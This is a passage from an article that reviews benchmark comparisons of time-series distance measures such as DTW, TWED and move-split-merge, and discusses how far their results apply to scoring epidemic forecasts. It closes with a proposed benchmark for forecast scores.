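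One of the nine measures, TQuEST, reduces a series to the periods spent above a threshold and compares when those periods start and end. Epidemiologists do something similar. TQuEST was less accurate than Euclidean distance on most collections, though Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it useless.

The advantage of warping shrank as the training set grew. On one simulated collection, DTW was no longer significantly better than Euclidean distance once there were 400 training series, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a series that already lines up. Someone searching a large library of simulated epidemics might therefore manage without warping. The same reasoning doesn't apply to scoring a forecast, because there is only one observed curve to compare it with.

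Wang and colleagues also showed how easily a useless measure can appear to win. They weighted the points in Euclidean distance by numbers from an animal's mitochondrial DNA, tried one starting position after another in a string of 16,564 letters, and kept the best result. The weighted measure consistently beat ordinary Euclidean distance on 20 collections because they had picked the starting position after looking at the test results. The developers of DPAA, a serious measure, had reported that it beat DTW on nine collections, but when they reran their experiments and chose the settings from the training data alone, DTW always won.

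### More measures, and one small winner

Giusti and Batista (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dissimilarity Measures for Time Series Classification*, tested 48 measures on 42 collections of time series. Most of the measures were lock-step measures from Cha's survey, and Giusti and Batista found no significant differences among these. Paparrizos, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking Four Long-Standing Misconceptions of Time-Series Distance Measures*, report that the study contained programming errors, and that in some cases the program used the real part of a complex number as the distance. The complex numbers presumably arose because some of Cha's formulas take square roots and standardised series contain negative values. Case counts are never negative, so those formulas are safer on epidemic curves than on the data in the archive.

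Serrà and Arcos (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Similarity Measures for Time Series Classification*, tested only seven measures, on 45 collections, but took more care to account for chance. They divided each collection into three parts, used each part in turn as the test set, and repeated this 20 times. They also included a "measure" that returned random numbers.

Time warp edit distance (TWED) had the best average rank, 2.29, compared with 3.00 for DTW, 4.40 for Euclidean distance and 7.99 for the random numbers. TWED's lead over the others was statistically significant overall, but it had the lowest error on only 20 of the 45 collections. The benefit of warping also varied widely. On the Trace collection, Euclidean distance mislabelled 17% of the series and DTW none, while on one set of fetal electrocardiograms each mislabelled about 11%.

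In *An Experimental Evaluation of Time Series Classification Using Various Distance Measures*, Górecki and Piasecki ran the same kind of test with 26 measures on 34 collections.

### Four beliefs, tested on 128 collections

The largest of these comparisons, by Paparrizos and colleagues (2020), tested 71 measures on 128 collections with eight ways of normalising the series. It took four months on 360 processor cores. Unlike Serrà and Arcos, they used the archive's own training and test sets, which makes the results easy to reproduce. But Serrà and Arcos had found that relying on a single split could change which measure did best on a collection.

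They tested four common beliefs, including that researchers should always z-normalise a series, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Of the 416 pairs formed from 52 lock-step measures and eight normalisations, 36 had a higher average accuracy than Euclidean distance with z-normalisation. A few measures beat that combination only with another normalisation. For any single measure, though, changing the normalisation made no significant difference. They had z-normalised all the data beforehand, which may have hidden some effects, so the case against always z-normalising is fairly weak.

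The case against Euclidean distance as the best lock-step measure is stronger. Manhattan (city block) distance was more accurate than Euclidean distance on 76 collections and less accurate on 41. On raw counts, Manhattan distance ranks forecasts in the same order as mean absolute error (MAE), and Euclidean distance ranks them in the same order as root mean squared error (RMSE). This is not evidence that MAE is the better score for forecasts, because recognising an abnormal heartbeat has no obvious connection with the harm done by one week of very large forecast error.

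The other two beliefs were that elastic measures are better than sliding ones, which hardly anyone had checked, and that DTW is the best elastic measure.

| Measure | Settings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | none | 68.6% |
| Manhattan distance | none | 70.2% |
| Cross-correlation (sliding) | none | 73.1% |
| DTW | no window | 72.5% |
| DTW | window of 10% of the length | 73.7% |
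| DTW | window tuned on training data | 75.2% |
| Edit distance with real penalty | none | 74.9% |
| Move-split-merge | c = 0.5 | 76.3% |
| Move-split-merge | c tuned on training data | 76.3% |
| TWED | tuned on training data | 76.3% |

Sliding one series along the other was slightly more accurate than DTW without a window. When Paparrizos and colleagues compared all the measures together, only move-split-merge, TWED and tuned DTW were significantly more accurate than sliding. With fixed settings, move-split-merge and TWED were also significantly more accurate than DTW.

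They chose those fixed settings after examining the test results, a practice Wang and colleagues had warned about, and they acknowledge that this is unfair to measures without settings. The choice probably matters little for move-split-merge, whose accuracy was almost identical when they tuned it on the training data.

### Seven categories of measure

In their 2024 survey, Paparrizos and colleagues sort more than 100 measures into seven categories. Most of the measures that people use on epidemic curves fit somewhere:

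| Category | How it compares two series | Epidemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-step | Each point with the point at the same time | MAE, RMSE |
| Sliding | Lock-step distance at every shift, keeping the smallest | Lowest MAE over shifts of up to four weeks |
| Elastic | Stretches or squeezes the time axis to match the series | DTW, EpiCurveSimilarity |
| Kernel | Maps both series into a space with more dimensions | No well-known example |
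| Feature-based | Compares a few descriptive numbers | Peak week, peak height, total |
| Model-based | Fits a model to each series and compares the models | Difference between fitted growth rates |
| Embedding | Compares new, often shorter, representations of the series | Resemblance to six basic shapes |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. The Wasserstein distance lets cases move in time, but its formula adds up the weekly gaps between two cumulative curves, so it is a lock-step distance on transformed data. The six shapes in the last row, which come from Srivastava and colleagues, could equally be called features. These shapes overlap, since a surge looks much like a steady increase. Srivastava and colleagues show that distance in terms of overlapping shapes equals a weighted distance along independent directions, so choosing the shapes also fixes the weights, even if they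 are never stated.

*DTW+S* (2023) combines two categories. It describes the local trend at each point of a curve with a column of numbers, then matches the columns of two curves with DTW. The method is meant for clustering epidemic curves and combining projections. Because it uses DTW, anyone scoring forecasts with it would still have to decide how much delay to allow without penalty.

The taxonomy does not include scores for probabilistic forecasts. The survey defines a distance as a function of two series of numbers, while the weighted interval score (WIS) compares a forecast distribution with a single observed count.

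### What the newer comparisons add

Recent work has moved on to series with several variables, such as cases, admissions and deaths recorded together. *Beyond the Dimensions* (2024) tested 12 measures and found that the best choice depended on the data and the task. *A Structured Study of Multivariate Time-Series Distance Measures* (2025) covered 30 measures, 13 normalisations, 30 data collections and three tasks. It found that newer elastic measures again beat DTW, especially after tuning, and that sliding measures offered the best compromise between accuracy and speed. *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2025 Paper* (2026) obtained the same main results.

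Z-normalising the series did no better than leaving them unchanged, though some other normalisations did better than z-normalisation. So removing the level and scale isn't always necessary even for grouping series, but this doesn't show that the same measures would rank forecasts sensibly.

Paparrizos and Bogireddy (2025), in *Time-Series Clustering*, looked at clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled series into groups. They ran 84 methods on the 128 collections and scored each mainly by the Rand index, the share of pairs of series that the method correctly puts together or keeps apart. None was significantly better than k-Shape, a ten-year-old method that uses the sliding shape-based distance. Its average Rand index was 0.734, compared with 0.716 for ordinary k-means clustering with Euclidean distance. (Paparrizos is one of the inventors of k-Shape, so an independent comparison would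 be welcome.)

The result for DTW depended on the clustering method. DTW beat Euclidean distance in a method that picks one real series as the centre of each group. But k-DBA, which averages the series in a group after warping them with DTW, did worse than k-means on 81 of the 128 collections. An earlier study by Holder and colleagues had found Euclidean distance better than DTW, a result Paparrizos and Bogireddy attribute to untuned settings. Since a measure's ranking can change this much between two ways of grouping the same data, its ranking in a classification test can't settle how well it would score forecasts.

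### When the distortion is the error

The 2024 survey lists distortions that can occur between two series of the same kind, including differences in scale and level, shifts in time, missing stretches and noise. A good measure for classification ignores these as far as possible. But in a forecast, a difference in scale is a magnitude error and a shift in time is a timing error, and these are most of what an evaluator wants to measure.

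Normalisation shows the problem clearly. After z-normalisation, the squared Euclidean distance between two series of n points is

d² = 2n(1 − r)

where r is their correlation. In the ten-week outbreak, this gives distances of 0 for the half-height forecast, 4.5 for the late one and 5.4 for the very late one. For the flat forecast the distance is undefined, as the correlation is.

Five of the other seven normalisations in the 2020 study also give the half-height forecast a perfect score: rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, subtracting the mean and dividing by the range, dividing by the median, dividing by the series' length as a vector, and multiplying one series by whatever factor best fits it to the other. The remaining two apply an S-shaped function to each value, which turns every count of 5 or more into almost 1, so all four forecasts would look nearly perfect on raw case counts.

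Scaling does not hide magnitude errors if it divides both curves by the same number, as in the EpiCurveSimilarity measure of Berkane and Majumder. A curve at half the correct height then stays at half the correct height.

Timing raises a similar difficulty. Tracing a leaf's outline from a different starting point shifts the curve but doesn't change the leaf, so a measure for comparing leaves should ignore the shift. A measure for forecasts should count a shift in time, because an epidemic that arrives two weeks later than forecast affects a hospital differently.

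The settings that work best for classification reflect this. For TWED, Paparrizos and colleagues chose a stiffness of 0.0001. Matching two points ten weeks apart adds only 0.002 standard deviations to the distance, so nearly all of the penalty for a delay comes from skipping weeks. Their setting for move-split-merge, c = 0.5, is also in standard deviations. Weekly counts in the ten-week outbreak have a standard deviation of 28 cases, so c equals 14 cases and the penalty is 28 cases for each week of delay. The late forecast would then score 56. That penalty might be reasonable, but the setting was chosen for classifying data such as heartbeats and leaf outlines, without considering how a week's delay affects a hospital.

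Classification tests also can't show what incentives a distance measure gives forecasters, because nobody in the tests chooses what to submit. DTW without a window, for example, gives a forecaster no reason to predict the right week.

Another limit of the nearest-neighbour comparisons described here is that their results would be the same if every distance were squared or replaced by its logarithm, because the label depends only on which training series is closest. These changes matter for forecasts because forecast scores are averaged. Suppose forecaster A has a distance of 5 in each of two outbreaks, while B has 1 and 8. B has the better average, 4.5 against 5, but A has the better average after squaring, 25 against 32.5.

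### What does carry over

The mathematical results apply to forecasts too. Move-split-merge and TWED are metrics and DTW isn't, whatever the data, so the limit on how much a revision can change a forecast's distance holds for the first two. Proofs that two formulas are equivalent also apply, and evaluators can use them to avoid reporting the same information twice.

Running times matter mainly for searching archives. For series of length n, the time grows in proportion to n for lock-step measures, roughly n log n for cross-correlation, and n² for most elastic measures. DTW's reputation for slowness is partly out of date. Wang and colleagues repeated a DTW search that had reportedly taken 552 seconds and finished it in 0.016 seconds, mainly by using a quick calculation to rule out series that couldn't be the closest.

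The findings on noise apply partly to forecasts. In the 2010 comparison, the measure that uses only the largest difference did badly. On a simulated collection called Two-Patterns, it mislabelled 80% of the series, compared with 9.5% for Euclidean distance and 3.9% for Manhattan distance. A batch of old cases reported at once can distort a forecast's score in the same way. But a true peak is also an extreme value, so a measure that gives less weight to extremes may give less weight to the week that matters most.

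The surveys apply much more directly to finding similar epidemics. For example, *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* uses soft-DTW to search for similar US regions. Counts differ greatly between the regions, but the coefficients that describe their local trends are comparable. Earlier work had found that data from neighbouring regions helped no more than the national average, which was a reason not to rely on location. Ignoring the size of the epidemic is right for this task, and move-split-merge or the shape-based distance would be sensible alternatives to try.

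### A benchmark for forecast scores

As of December 2026, no published benchmark seems to test which distance measure best ranks epidemic forecasts. The closest is Berkane and Majumder's, which tests how well programs read curves from images. The Swedish study compared measures on epidemic curves, but it used only 27 scenarios and tuned its own measure on those same scenarios. Adiga and colleagues and Panja and colleagues each assembled a large collection of outbreaks, but they compared forecasting models and took the error measures as given.

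A suitable benchmark could start with archived forecasts from the hubs, together with the first published and final counts. The organisers would add altered copies of real curves, some shifted by a known number of weeks, some scaled up or down and some flattened, to show how heavily each measure weights one kind of error relative to another. They should also include a few forecasts with no epidemic as a check, much as Serrà and Arcos included random numbers.

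The benchmark would also need a standard that doesn't come from any of the measures. Epidemiologists could compare pairs of forecasts, without knowing who made them, and choose the one that would have been more useful for a stated decision. Alternatively, the organisers could simulate the decision and calculate the losses, such as bed shortages or idle staff. A measure's score would be the share of pairs that it ranks in the same order as the standard. Distinguishing a measure that agrees with the standard on 75% of pairs from one that agrees on 65% would take roughly 330 independent pairs for each measure. Pairs from the same outbreak aren't independent, so the forecasts would have to come from many outbreaks.

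Developers would choose their settings on some seasons and diseases and report results on others. To test incentives separately, the organisers would give a simulated forecaster known beliefs, calculate which submission has the best expected score, and check whether that submission matches the beliefs. A measure could agree perfectly with the epidemiologists on finished forecasts and still fail this test.

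Experts would disagree about some pairs, so several should judge each one. If they agree with each other only 80% of the time, a measure that matches them 78% of the time is about as good as anyone could expect. The organisers should also report results for each decision separately, because a measure that works well for ordering beds may work badly for scheduling staff.
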